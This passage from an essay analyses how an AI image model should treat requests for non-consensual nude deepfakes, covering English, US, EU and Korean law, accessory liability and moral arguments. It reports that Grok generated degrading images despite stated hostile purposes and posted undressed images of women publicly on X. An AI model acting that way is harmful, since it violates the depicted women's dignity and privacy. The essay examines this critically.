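Anyone can claim to be the person in the photograph. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 100 of 1,000 requests for nudes come from the person in the photograph and 900 from people who want a nude of someone else without her consent. If only 5% of the 900 pretend to be the subject, there are 45 false claims and 100 true ones, so about 69% of the claims are true. If a model refuses pictures of other people but accepts "this is me", more of the 900 will start to say it, and the claim becomes less reliable. At 60%, there are 540 false claims, and only about 16% of the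 claims are true.

Evidence about who uses dedicated nudification tools is indirect, but it does not suggest that many customers upload pictures of themselves. According to Gibson and colleagues, 19 of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. The apps in Williams's study were clearly directed at men, but only 12 of the 29 could produce a sexually explicit image of a man. If a man uploaded his own photograph to one of the others, the result had a female body. The companies behind those apps therefore probably did not expect male customers to upload pictures of themselves. General-purpose assistants have a wider range of users, and the share of honest requests there may be higher.

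A false claim of identity does not prove that there was no consent. A man whose girlfriend asked him to make the picture might say "this is me" because he has found that the model refuses when he tells the truth. He has then lied to the model but has not committed an offence under section 66E. A more worrying case is a woman who uploads her flatmate's photograph as her own. She knows whose face it is, so she has not made an innocent mistake about identity, and she has given the model no information about what the flatmate wants.

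The conversation sometimes contains clues about whether the user is the person pictured. If the user wrote earlier about "my flatmate's holiday photos" and then uploads a beach picture as a self-portrait, there is good reason to doubt that claim. Most other clues are weak. A picture that looks like a selfie could come from anyone's social media page. Relying on a mismatch between the user's apparent sex and the subject's could lead the model to refuse transgender users in particular. If the same face appeared as "me" in an earlier conversation, that shows only that the user has made the claim before. A live comparison between the user's face and the photograph would be far better evidence, but the provider has to arrange it, because the user's word is no substitute.

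## Intent to distress, humiliate or gain sexual gratification

The law can make a requester's reason for wanting a picture an element of an offence, separate from his beliefs about consent. In English law, that reason matters a great deal in the offences of sharing intimate images but hardly at all in the offence of creating a deepfake. In some American states, guilt depends on it.

### Intent, purpose, motive and foresight

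The man in request B intends to create a nude picture of his colleague, because that is what he is trying to do. His purpose is what he wants the picture for, such as arousing himself or embarrassing her in front of the office. His motive is his reason for that purpose, perhaps that she won a promotion he had wanted. Foresight is what he expects to happen, whether or not he wants it. He may realise that the picture would distress her if she found it, and hope that she never does.

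Where a law requires an intention to cause distress, foreseeing distress is usually not enough. The exception comes from *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case in which the House of Lords held that a jury may find that someone intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow from his act and he knew that. If courts apply this test to intimate images, a man who keeps a sexual deepfake of a colleague hidden on his phone does not intend to distress her. If he emails it to her whole team, a jury could find that he intended to humiliate her, even if he says he only wanted to make them laugh.

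Motive is rarely an element. It can help to prove a purpose, though, and a judge may consider it when choosing a sentence.

### The sharing offences in section 66B

Section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* has been in force since 31 January 2024. It contains three offences of sharing a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without their consent, so it covers deepfakes as well as genuine pictures. (A fourth offence covers threats to share.)

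| Subsection | Purpose the prosecution must prove | Is a reasonable belief in consent an answer? | Is there a reasonable-excuse defence? | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66B(1) | None | Yes | Yes | Six months |
| 66B(2) | To cause the depicted person alarm, distress or humiliation | No | No | Two years |
| 66B(3) | Sexual gratification, for the sharer or someone else | Yes | No | Two years |

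Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about non-consensual creation and sharing of intimate images* (2024) records that, two weeks after the section came into force, the Archbishop asked a minister in the House of Lords what non-malicious sharing would be. The Law Commission had already given examples, all of which the first offence covers: sharing intimate images for a joke, for money, in exchange for other images, to gain status, or because the person felt like it.

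The second offence is unusual because a person can commit it despite a reasonable belief in consent. This is probably because someone trying to humiliate a woman seldom thinks she has agreed. Read literally, however, the subsection also applies to a man who reasonably but wrongly thinks his partner has agreed to a humiliating picture as part of a sexual game.

If prosecutors charge one of the more serious offences but cannot prove the purpose, the court may still convict the accused of the first offence, which carries a lower maximum sentence.

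The Law Commission proposed this structure to reflect how blameworthy the offender is, and said that the level and type of harm are not directly related to motivation. It also recommended that adults imprisoned for the sexual gratification offence automatically go on the sex offenders' register, so their purpose would still matter after the sentence ends.

### How the creation offence lost its purpose requirement

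Before section 66B, disclosing a private sexual photograph was a crime in England and Wales only if the person intended to cause distress. 5KBW, a barristers' chambers, links that requirement to the low number of prosecutions. The Law Commission found the same weakness in the voyeurism and upskirting offences, which required one or both of the purposes now in section 66B. Someone could admit to taking or sharing a picture without consent and still avoid prosecution because nobody could prove why they had done it. More than 300 of the 354 people and organisations that responded in writing to the Commission's consultation supported an offence that applied whatever the motive.

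That recommendation covered taking and sharing images. The Commission decided against an offence of making a deepfake, and *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) sets out and criticises its reasons. The Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but it thought that a person who never learns of the image suffers little or no harm, and that the serious harm comes with sharing. It therefore thought that an offence of making would interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression. *Deepfakes and the criminal law* (Solicitors Journal) quotes the Commission's view that such an offence would also be difficult to enforce.

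Allen replied that the Commission had contradicted itself, because elsewhere in its report it recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm, which implies that the wrong lies in the act. She also argued that making a deepfake exposes its subject to the risk of a leak. Her first point is a strong objection to the Commission's reasoning about harm, but a legislature could consistently punish only acts that are dangerous enough to deserve it without requiring prosecutors to prove harm in each case.

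Politicians at first proposed a creation offence limited by purpose. In January 2024, a proposed amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill would have covered people who created intimate deepfakes for sexual gratification, to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or in connection with other sexual offences (Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2024)). The government announced its own version on 16 April. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024), it applied to people who made such images to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and carried an unlimited fine.

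Campaigners welcomed the offence but criticised the intent requirement. End Violence Against Women, a coalition of women's organisations, objected that guilt would depend on the perpetrator's intentions instead of the victim's consent. A campaigner quoted in Stylist's *Creating sexually explicit deepfake images is set to become illegal* called the requirement a "get out of jail free" card, because evidence of intent is so hard to find. The amendment lapsed on 30 May, when the parliamentary session ended before the general election (Digital Policy Alert, *Rejected amendment to Criminal Justice Bill criminalising creation of sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024).

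Under the new government's draft of 22 January 2025, published in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, creating a sexual deepfake of someone without consent would still be an offence only if the creator intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. The maximum penalty was a fine.

Lord Ponsonby dropped the draft after six days. When the Lords debated it on 28 January, he moved the amendment only so that he could withdraw it, and promised a replacement with no additional intent element (Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025)). He brought the replacement to the House on 5 February and said that creating such images should count as a criminal violation of privacy "whatever the perpetrator's purpose" (Parallel Parliament).

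The table applies the abandoned draft and section 66E to request B. It assumes that the colleague did not agree and that the man had no reasonable grounds for thinking she did.

| Why he wants the picture | Draft of January 2025 | Section 66E |
|---|---|---|
| To arouse himself | Guilty | Guilty |
| To humiliate her | Guilty | Guilty |
| To sell it to someone who wants it for arousal | Probably guilty, because another person's gratification counts | Guilty |
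| As a private joke he expects her never to see | Not guilty | Guilty |
| To find out how good the software is | Not guilty | Guilty, unless he proves a reasonable excuse |

### Whether purpose should matter

Lord Pannick, who supported Baroness Owen's campaign, told the Lords that a purpose requirement would invite "all sorts of spurious explanations". A defendant would say that he had not meant to upset anyone or was not seeking sexual gratification. This worry is fair for the last two rows of the table but less convincing for the first two, because a court can often infer a sexual purpose from a sexually explicit picture. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Lord Ponsonby mentioned successful prosecutions for upskirting in which the woman never knew she was a victim. Upskirting requires proof of one of the same two purposes, so prosecutors can evidently prove them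 without her evidence.

Baroness Owen also argued, at an earlier stage recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, that a consent-based offence spares victims the trauma of proving the perpetrator's motive. Under an intent-based offence, prosecutors would have to prove motive, but the trial would often examine the relationship between the perpetrator and the victim. The victim would probably have to describe old arguments and answer questions about whether the two of them used to joke in this way.

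Now that the intent requirement has been dropped, a defendant can still argue under the reasonable-excuse defence that his picture was art, but he has to prove it. Under the draft, the prosecution would have had to prove a forbidden purpose. Claiming that the picture was a joke would help him even less, because section 66E covers images made as jokes as well as those made out of a grudge, and few courts would call a joke a reasonable excuse.

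The main argument for a purpose requirement is that intent affects blame. Someone who makes a crude picture out of curiosity and deletes it has behaved badly, but many people would hesitate to consider him as blameworthy as a man who sets out to destroy a woman's confidence. Criminal law normally distinguishes between such cases, as the sharing offences do. Lord Browne of Ladyton, who favoured a consent-based offence, suggested treating bad intent as an aggravating factor that could lead to the highest sentences.

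Parliament did not add a more serious tier to section 66E, which leaves the penalties uneven. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of taking an intimate photograph without consent, with the same three tiers as section 66B, but the offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Once it is, a man who photographs a colleague undressing in order to humiliate her will face up to two years in prison. If he makes a deepfake of her for the same reason, the maximum is six months, unless he shares it or commits another offence.

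Opponents of a broad offence also worry about criminalising too many people, especially children. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so a 14-year-old boy who makes a nude deepfake of a teacher can commit the offence in section 66E. Lord Ponsonby acknowledged the concern and said ministers would work with the Department for Education. But the abandoned draft would have protected few such boys, because a pupil who makes that picture is usually trying to humiliate the teacher or arouse himself. Prosecutors' discretion to decide that a case is not in the public interest protects these boys better.

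The draft would not have exempted images made for private fantasy. The most sympathetic offender is a man who makes a picture for himself, tells nobody and deletes it, but his purpose is sexual gratification, which the draft expressly covered. Only an offence limited to intent to cause distress or humiliation, such as the April 2024 version as the government announced it, would have excluded him.

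Some experiments have tested whether the public shares these distinctions. For *Deepfake Privacy*, Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults, most of whom wanted criminal penalties for creating pornographic deepfakes without consent. Labelling a video as fictional made other deepfakes seem less wrong but not pornographic ones, so people apparently don't accept a lack of intent to deceive as an excuse for fake pornography. In experiments with short written scenarios, Dean Fido, Jaya Rao and Craig Harper (2022) found that judgements were somewhat milder when the maker kept the image for his own sexual gratification than when he shared it. Those scenarios differ in both the maker's purpose and the victim's exposure, so the comparison cannot show that purpose alone made the difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the image private in every scenario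 and change only the reason for making it.

### Why some American laws keep an intent to harm

American legislators have a further reason to require a bad purpose, because the First Amendment protects much offensive expression. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, so the state must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit. Four state courts have considered how these tests apply to laws against sharing intimate images.

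Vermont's statute requires an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person depicted. In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the Vermont Supreme Court upheld it under strict scrutiny and cited the demanding intent requirement as one reason the law was narrow enough. A legislator who read only that decision might well have concluded that requiring an intent to harm was the safest wording.

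The Illinois statute does not require such intent. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the defendant had found nude pictures that another woman sent to the defendant's fiancé. After the engagement ended, he told people that the breakup was her fault, and she sent the pictures to one of his relatives to give her side of the story. Her lawyers argued that the law was too broad because it did not require malice. The Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that the victim loses her privacy whatever the sender's motive. The case shows why motive can be misleading, since the defendant may have mainly wanted to defend her reputation.

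In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a statute whose basic offence requires no intent to harm, and upheld it. Intent to harass is one of several factors that make the Minnesota offence a felony, much as section 66B uses intent to define its more serious offences.

The Texas case *Ex parte Jones* (2021) shows that a court can protect innocent people through a mental element about consent, without requiring an intent to harm. A lower court had struck down the state's law as unconstitutional in 2018, partly because it might punish someone who forwarded a picture without knowing that its subject objected. The legislature responded by adding a requirement of intent to harm. The state's highest criminal court later upheld the older wording by reading it to require that the accused knew there was no consent or consciously ignored a substantial risk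 that there was none.

These decisions concerned genuine pictures that someone expected to stay private. A deepfake of the colleague in request B discloses nothing true about her body, so a state defending a deepfake law must rely on another interest, such as her dignity, sexual autonomy or reputation. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false (*United States v. Alvarez*, 2012). When it struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography in 2002, it did not rule on images made by altering pictures of real children, which it said implicate those children's interests. That remark helps the states, because a realistic nude of an identifiable woman affects a real person in a similar way.

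Cautious drafting is understandable while US laws differ on whether sexual deepfake offences require intent to harm. Virginia punishes the malicious dissemination of nude images, including fabricated ones, only if the person intends to coerce, harass or intimidate. Texas's separate offence of producing or distributing sexual deepfake videos, created in 2023, does not require intent to harm, although the state's law on genuine pictures does. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires either intent to harm or actual harm.

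In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the production and distribution charges proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal. The possession charge did not require the images to show a real child, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases about deepfakes of real people. But it suggests that American courts may examine offences of purely private creation more closely than offences of publication.

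### What a model can infer about purpose

Some requesters state their purpose. Baroness Owen read the Lords messages from men who had posted clothed photographs and asked others to make sexual images from them (Parallel Parliament). One man wanted a woman "done for two reasons": she was hot, and she had a huge ego that the picture would humble. He admitted both of the purposes in section 66B, and Owen called his message one of the milder examples. Another man told readers to do whatever they wanted to a woman and added "Degrade her".

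Campaigners selected those messages, and the men who wrote them were trying to interest other people in the task. Someone using an image model has less reason to state a purpose, because there is no one to persuade, though some users will still state one. In the Reuters test of Grok, reporters stated a degrading purpose in many prompts and still received the images, which shows that a model can fail to act on such a statement in practice.

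If the user states no purpose, the model has three weaker kinds of evidence: the content he asks for, his earlier messages and his choice of target. Words written across a woman's body, or a picture of her on her knees in her own office, suggest a wish to humiliate, although some people find humiliation arousing and he may want only sexual gratification. Earlier messages can be more revealing. A man who spends an hour complaining about his former wife's lawyer and then uploads the lawyer's photograph gives the model good grounds for suspicion. The choice of target helps least. A request for a nude of an ex-girlfriend could come from spite, longing or an old agreement between them. A request for a nude of a famous actress is more likely to be sexual than hostile, but neither target is a reliable guide to intent.

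Purposes can also be mixed, and they can change. A man might make a picture of a colleague for arousal in March and send it to her husband in June after an argument. Even if the model had correctly identified his purpose in March, it could not have known that he would later send the picture or why.

Sexual gratification is easier to infer than hostility, since most people who ask for a realistic nude of someone they know probably want it at least partly for that purpose. But because the purpose is so common, inferring it does little to distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. A husband whose wife asked him for the picture also has a sexual purpose, and an innocent one. The purpose in section 66B(3) identifies worse behaviour only among people who already lack consent.

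### Satire and the intent to humiliate

A purpose requirement may not protect the artist in request D, who wants to make a political point with a nude of a head of government. Satirists often want their targets to feel humiliated, and under the draft of January 2025 that intention would have been enough for guilt. The draft contained no reasonable-excuse defence, so an artist who made a photorealistic nude to ridicule a prime minister might have been in a worse position than under section 66E, where the court can consider an excuse.

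The artist could argue that the aim was to criticise a policy and that the prime minister's humiliation was a foreseen side effect. A court applying the *Woollin* test might reject that argument, since humiliation is close to certain if the picture becomes public. But the court would also have to interpret the offence in line with the right to freedom of expression, so a conviction would be far from inevitable.

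The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a parody advertisement in which Falwell, a well-known preacher, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother, and he sued for emotional distress. The Court held unanimously that intent to cause distress could not by itself make satire of a public figure unlawful. Falwell also had to show that the magazine had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of fact, and nobody could reasonably have read the parody as factual. A photorealistic nude is different because a viewer who finds it without the artist's caption may take it for a real photograph.

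A model handling request D should therefore spend little effort on deciding whether the artist is hostile to the prime minister, because hostility is normal in political satire and does not make it wrongful. The form of the picture matters more, and the model can control it. The model could offer an ink caricature, which would express the same hostility without looking like a photograph and would stay outside section 66E.

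### Inferring purpose from who is asking

When there is little evidence of a request's purpose, a model may judge it by the kind of person who seems to be asking. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, this can happen without anyone intending it, because a model might learn in training that men commit more violent crime than women. Even if the requester's sex isn't stated, the model could react to a first name, a hobby or a way of writing that is more common among men.

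Even as statistics, this reasoning is often wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of every 1,000 people who ask for a nude of someone they know are men, and that 540 of the men and 40 of the 100 women want to humiliate the subject. Men then make up 93% of the people with a hostile purpose:

540 ÷ (540 + 40) ≈ 93%

Of the men who ask for these pictures, 60% have a hostile purpose, compared with 40% of the women and 58% of all requesters. Learning that a requester is a man therefore raises the estimate by only two percentage points. Men make up about 93% of requesters with a hostile purpose, and a model that mistook this figure for the share of men who have one would treat almost every man as hostile. If it refused men and helped women, then among 1,000 requesters it would turn away 360 men with no hostile purpose and make pictures for 40 women who had one.

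It could also break the law. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a business that provides a service generally may not treat a customer less favourably because of sex, even if accurate statistics support the distinction. A neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but a proxy that tracks sex exactly counts as sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council had discriminated directly, despite its kind motive, by giving free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

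Proxies such as a requester's sex can also make a model too lenient. If it assumes that men want sexual pictures only of women, it may treat a man's upload of a male colleague's photograph as a joke and make a picture that humiliates the colleague. The model should therefore ignore a requester's apparent sex, age, nationality and first language when it estimates purpose. What the requester has written about the person in the picture is better evidence and carries much less risk of discrimination.

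### When an unknown purpose changes the decision

Under section 66E, the man's purpose does not help to decide request B. Without good evidence that the colleague consented, a harmless reason for wanting the picture would not make it lawful, except in the rare case of a reasonable excuse. The model therefore does not need to ask him why he wants it, and asking might do harm, because he could infer that the right answer will get him the picture.

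Evidence of the user's purpose becomes useful when the evidence of consent is good. Suppose a woman has confirmed through a reliable process that her husband may make a nude picture of her, and he then tells the model that he plans to send it to her parents. The model should refuse, because it would be helping him towards a sharing offence. She may have consented to him making the picture, but she is unlikely to have known about the plan. If he says nothing about his plans, the model has no reason to assume that they are hostile.

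Intent also matters for pictures that do not meet the definition of an intimate image. A fully clothed picture of a colleague crawling on a lead is not an offence under section 66E, with or without her consent. Whether it is part of a campaign of harassment depends largely on what the requester means to do with it. Most people who ask for silly pictures of their colleagues mean no harm, so the model should help with such requests unless the conversation contains a reason not to, such as a message saying that she cried after the last one.

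Where the local law requires an intent to harass, as Virginia's does for dissemination, lack of consent does not establish that a requester whose purpose is unknown will commit that offence. But a provider that also serves users in England cannot safely rely on that requirement, because a requester can disguise his location and English law would make the same picture criminal for lack of consent alone.

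## Sharing offences when the model sees only the creation

In England and Wales, the man in request B can commit an offence by making a nude picture of his colleague, even if he keeps it hidden on his phone. American federal law does not generally make that a crime until he publishes the picture. Where only sharing is criminal, a model that makes the picture has helped with a lawful act, but the picture may become part of a crime if he shares it, even years later.

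### The American publication offence

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a digital forgery, which is a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable person. If that person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove four conditions:

- She did not consent to the publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
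- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did harm her psychologically, financially, in her reputation or in some other way.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The U.S. Congress defined consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion, so a wife's unspoken wish would not count. Under the Act, neither her consent to an image's creation nor her having once sent it to somebody establishes consent to its publication.

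The Act does not define "publish". A post on an open website surely qualifies, but a message to one friend may not, even though telling a single other person is enough in defamation law. The Act also leaves unclear whether the publisher must know that the person depicted did not consent, because "knowingly" comes before "publish" and consent appears later, in the list of conditions. American courts often presume that a requirement of knowledge extends to every fact that makes conduct criminal. If they do so here, a publisher who honestly but foolishly believed the person had agreed would be innocent.

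A picture can be part of a federal crime even if it is never shared. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress carries up to 18 months in prison.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act did both. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). Over about six months he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes. He sent one woman's co-workers videos that appeared to show her having sex with her father, and he demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers, threatening to circulate images of their daughters if they refused. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man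 Behind Bars*). That sentence also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, so it is a poor guide to what a court would impose for publishing a forgery alone.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models. Prosecutors charged him with producing the images of children, but for the forgeries of adults the charge under the new Act was publication, which happened after the software had generated them. A model that received one of his requests would not have had access to his threats or his messages to the co-workers unless he had typed them in. Beck, in *The Rabbit Hole*, infers from the number of tools that Strahler probably looked for models made for adult content.

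Beck found two other cases under the Act by July 2026, neither of which had reached a conviction. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York accuses one man in each case of posting forgeries on adult websites. The alleged victims include celebrities, elected officials and acquaintances of the defendants, and one album allegedly started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. In June, federal agents seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of forgeries. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey called this the first domain seizure under the Act. Prosecutors have so far pursued people who published on a large scale or harassed persistently, and Beck questions how much the Act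 can do about isolated images of one former girlfriend or classmate.

### The European directive and the Korean change

Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) requires member states to create a similar offence. It applies to anyone who intentionally produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public online, without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause that person serious harm. The offence does not cover production alone or every kind of sharing, since the preamble explains that material is accessible to the public when it could reach "a number of persons". The office group chat might meet that test, depending on its size, but a message to one friend probably would not.

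A European prosecutor has to show that serious harm was likely, which a court can infer from the circumstances, whereas an American prosecutor has to show actual harm or an intent to cause it. The laws also differ in a way that affects request B, in which the man wants a nude. A woman standing naked in a picture is not obviously "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Article 5 also covers publishing images of a person's intimate parts, but lawyers can dispute whether that includes parts that software invented.

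The directive sets only a minimum, so a member state may punish private creation as well. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1385* gives 14 June 2027 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Until then, the law that applies to a European user may not meet even that minimum.

Under a 2020 amendment to South Korea's special law on sexual crimes, making a sexual deepfake against a person's will was an offence only if the maker intended to distribute it, so makers could argue that they had wanted the picture for themselves. In September 2024, after reports that pupils had been circulating deepfakes of classmates and teachers on Telegram, the National Assembly removed the intent requirement and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such material, with a maximum sentence of three years.

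The table applies each law to request B, assuming that the colleague did not agree, the man knew this, and he has no excuse.

| Law | He keeps the picture to himself | He sends it to one friend | He posts it on an open website |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creation offence | Creation and sharing offences | Creation and sharing offences |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No offence | Unclear, because "publish" has no definition | Offence, if he meant to harm her or did |
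| Minimum under the EU directive | No offence required | Probably no offence required | Offence if serious harm is likely, though a plain nude is doubtful |
| South Korea before the change | Offence only if he made it in order to distribute it | Depends on whether this counts as distribution | Offence |
| South Korea since the change | Offence | Offence | Offence |

### Helping with a crime that may never happen

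Most legal systems punish people who help others commit crimes, and these rules offer some guidance when it is unknown how a picture will be used. They apply to people and companies, not to a model, so suppose that a human illustrator makes the picture in request B with only the information the model was given.

In English law, a person can be guilty under sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 of assisting an offence that nobody goes on to commit. Section 44 requires an act capable of assisting an offence and an intention to assist it. The fact that the assistance was foreseeable does not by itself establish that intention. An illustrator who draws the nude for a fee, and realises that the client might post it, does not fall within section 44.

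Section 45 instead requires the illustrator to believe that the client will commit the offence and that the picture will help him do so. If the client has not stated a plan, the illustrator may suspect that he will share the picture but does not believe that he will. If the client says "I'm putting it in the office chat tonight", the illustrator has good reason to believe it, and the picture plainly helps because the client would have nothing to post without it.

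The illustrator may still be unsure whether the colleague agreed to the posting. To be liable under section 47, a helper must believe that the future act will happen, but need only be reckless about circumstances such as the lack of consent. An illustrator who knows there is a serious chance that the colleague did not agree, and goes ahead without a good reason, is reckless. It is also enough for the illustrator to be reckless about whether the client reasonably believes she consented. The Act gives helpers a defence if they acted reasonably, but few courts would think it reasonable to supply a nude of the client's colleague for an office chat on his word alone.

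Section 46 covers a person whose act could assist several offences, who believes that at least one of them will happen but not which. Its usual example is a driver who takes an armed man to a house without knowing whether he plans robbery or murder. Read literally, it might also apply to the operator of an image service. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each of 1,000 non-consensual pictures has a 1% chance of ending up online. The chance that at least one does is:

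1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The operator could be almost certain that some customer will share the picture he makes, even though it could not believe this of any particular customer. Courts are unlikely to convict every general-purpose service on that basis, and the defence of acting reasonably would protect a company with proper safeguards. An operator that had no safeguards and knew what its customers did would be at much greater risk of conviction.

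American federal law requires more from the prosecution, which must prove that somebody committed the crime. Anyone who aided and abetted it is then punishable as if he had committed it himself. If the man never publishes the picture, nobody has committed a publication offence that could have been aided.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out what a helper must know and intend in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Someone on the sellers' side had fired a gun after a marijuana deal went wrong, and prosecutors charged Rosemond with using the gun during a drug crime or helping whoever did. The Court held that a helper must take a positive step towards the crime and intend to facilitate it. A helper who actively participates with full knowledge of the circumstances that make up the crime has that intent. The helper must also learn of those circumstances early enough to walk away, so Rosemond had to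 know about the gun in advance.

Posting is like the gun in that case. If the client mentions it only after the illustrator has handed over the picture, the illustrator did not knowingly aid the publication. But any help after that would be given knowingly. A model that learns of the plan only after making the nude should not then crop it for a particular website or write a caption for it.

The helper must also know that the colleague has refused. An illustrator who hears "she agreed, and I'm posting it tonight" knows about the posting but not that she objects, so he would probably be acquitted under American law but might be convicted under section 45. The main exception is wilful blindness, where a person strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. In a footnote, the *Rosemond* Court left open the case of someone who incidentally helps a crime without joining in,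 such as a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use it. Someone who provides pictures to strangers looks more like the shopkeeper than like someone who joins in the crime.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a civil anti-terrorism statute, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, saying that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies served everyone and had given the group no special treatment, their recommendation software handled its posts like any others, and their services had no close connection to the attack.

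An image provider could use much of this argument in a civil case if the requester had stated no plan, because it offers the same service to everyone with no particular crime in mind. But an image model makes the forgery itself, whereas the platforms in *Taamneh* carried material that other people had made. The Court also accepted that a business might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. The decision would do little to protect a website that advertises undressing women in photos.

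| Rule | No stated plan | "She agreed, and I'm posting it tonight" | "She'll be furious when I post it tonight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 44 | Not guilty | Guilty only if the illustrator intends to assist the offence | Guilty only if the illustrator intends to assist the offence |
| Section 45 | Not guilty, unless the illustrator believes he will share it | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| US aiding and abetting, if he does publish | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
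| *Taamneh*, applied by analogy to a civil claim | Claim likely to fail | Arguable | Strong claim |

The middle column is the most useful for a law-following model. Once the man says he plans to post the deepfake, only consent is in doubt. His word is no better evidence of consent than it was before, and he now also needs the colleague's permission to publish it. The model should refuse, even in a country where a jury would acquit a human helper.

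The model should not rely much on the rules in the left-hand column. They determine when the state may punish someone for another person's crime, so they require proof of what the helper believed. A model that has to avoid an undue risk of illegality cannot ignore a one-in-ten chance of publication merely because that chance is too low to support a belief that publication will happen.

### When the system posts the picture itself

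When the system that makes a picture also publishes it, there is little doubt about whether it will be shared. Beck describes how X users frequently comment on women's ordinary photographs and ask Grok to generate inappropriate images of them. If Grok replies with a picture, it appears publicly beneath the woman's own post, where her friends and employer may be the first to see it. The user does not have to download it or decide afterwards to share it.

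A bot of this kind produces the material and makes it accessible to the public, which are the two parts of the conduct in Article 5 of the directive. In the United States, the user may have published the forgery by using the bot, much as he could by scheduling a post. Prosecutors might also argue that the company published it, but they would have to show that it did so knowingly. The company would answer that no employee knew about that picture, which would be less convincing after a month of complaints about identical pictures.

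Two protections that American internet companies often rely on would help less than usual. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from many claims about their users' posts, but it does not block federal prosecutions. Congress also extended an existing defence to the new publication offence. That defence protects those who merely provide access to a network, and it does not cover a service that creates the content, such as an image bot.

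The same issue is harder to see when an AI agent has access to a user's accounts. A man might ask an agent to make a deepfake nude and email it to his team, or to save it in a folder called "Friday". If 40 colleagues can open that folder, saving the file there shares it with them. Or he might have told the agent months ago to post every finished picture to his channel. That instruction amounts to a stated plan to share the picture, even if today's request does not mention posting.

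An agent has better evidence about sharing than a chatbot does, because it can check who will be able to see the file. Before saving or sending an intimate picture of a real person, it should compare that audience with what the person agreed to. If a wife has reliably confirmed that her husband may have the picture, the agent can save it in his private folder and decline to post it. If there is no good evidence that she agreed to the picture at all, saving it and declining only to post it would make little sense, because he could post it himself in a few seconds.

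### Whether a private deepfake wrongs anyone

Where creating a deepfake privately is legal, a model's refusal may have to be based on the risk that the deepfake will be shared later or on the view that creating it is wrong in itself. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it is.

Carl Öhman set out the difficulty in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2019). Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent, and most think it is permissible to have a sexual fantasy about her. But if the maker shows the deepfake to nobody and she never learns of it, it is hard to say how the two differ morally. Both use her appearance for his arousal, and neither affects her life. Either the private deepfake is permissible, or the fantasy is wrong too, or there is a difference that still needs explaining.

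Öhman argued that a private deepfake is hard to tell apart from a fantasy when considered as a single act, but that the two differ as social practices. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly targets women and contributes to their degradation, he argued, whereas private fantasy as such does not contribute to it. This explains why the practice is bad, but it gives the woman in the picture a rather weak complaint, because any other woman could also object that the maker had contributed to the degradation of women in general. The argument also applies less well to a deepfake of a man.

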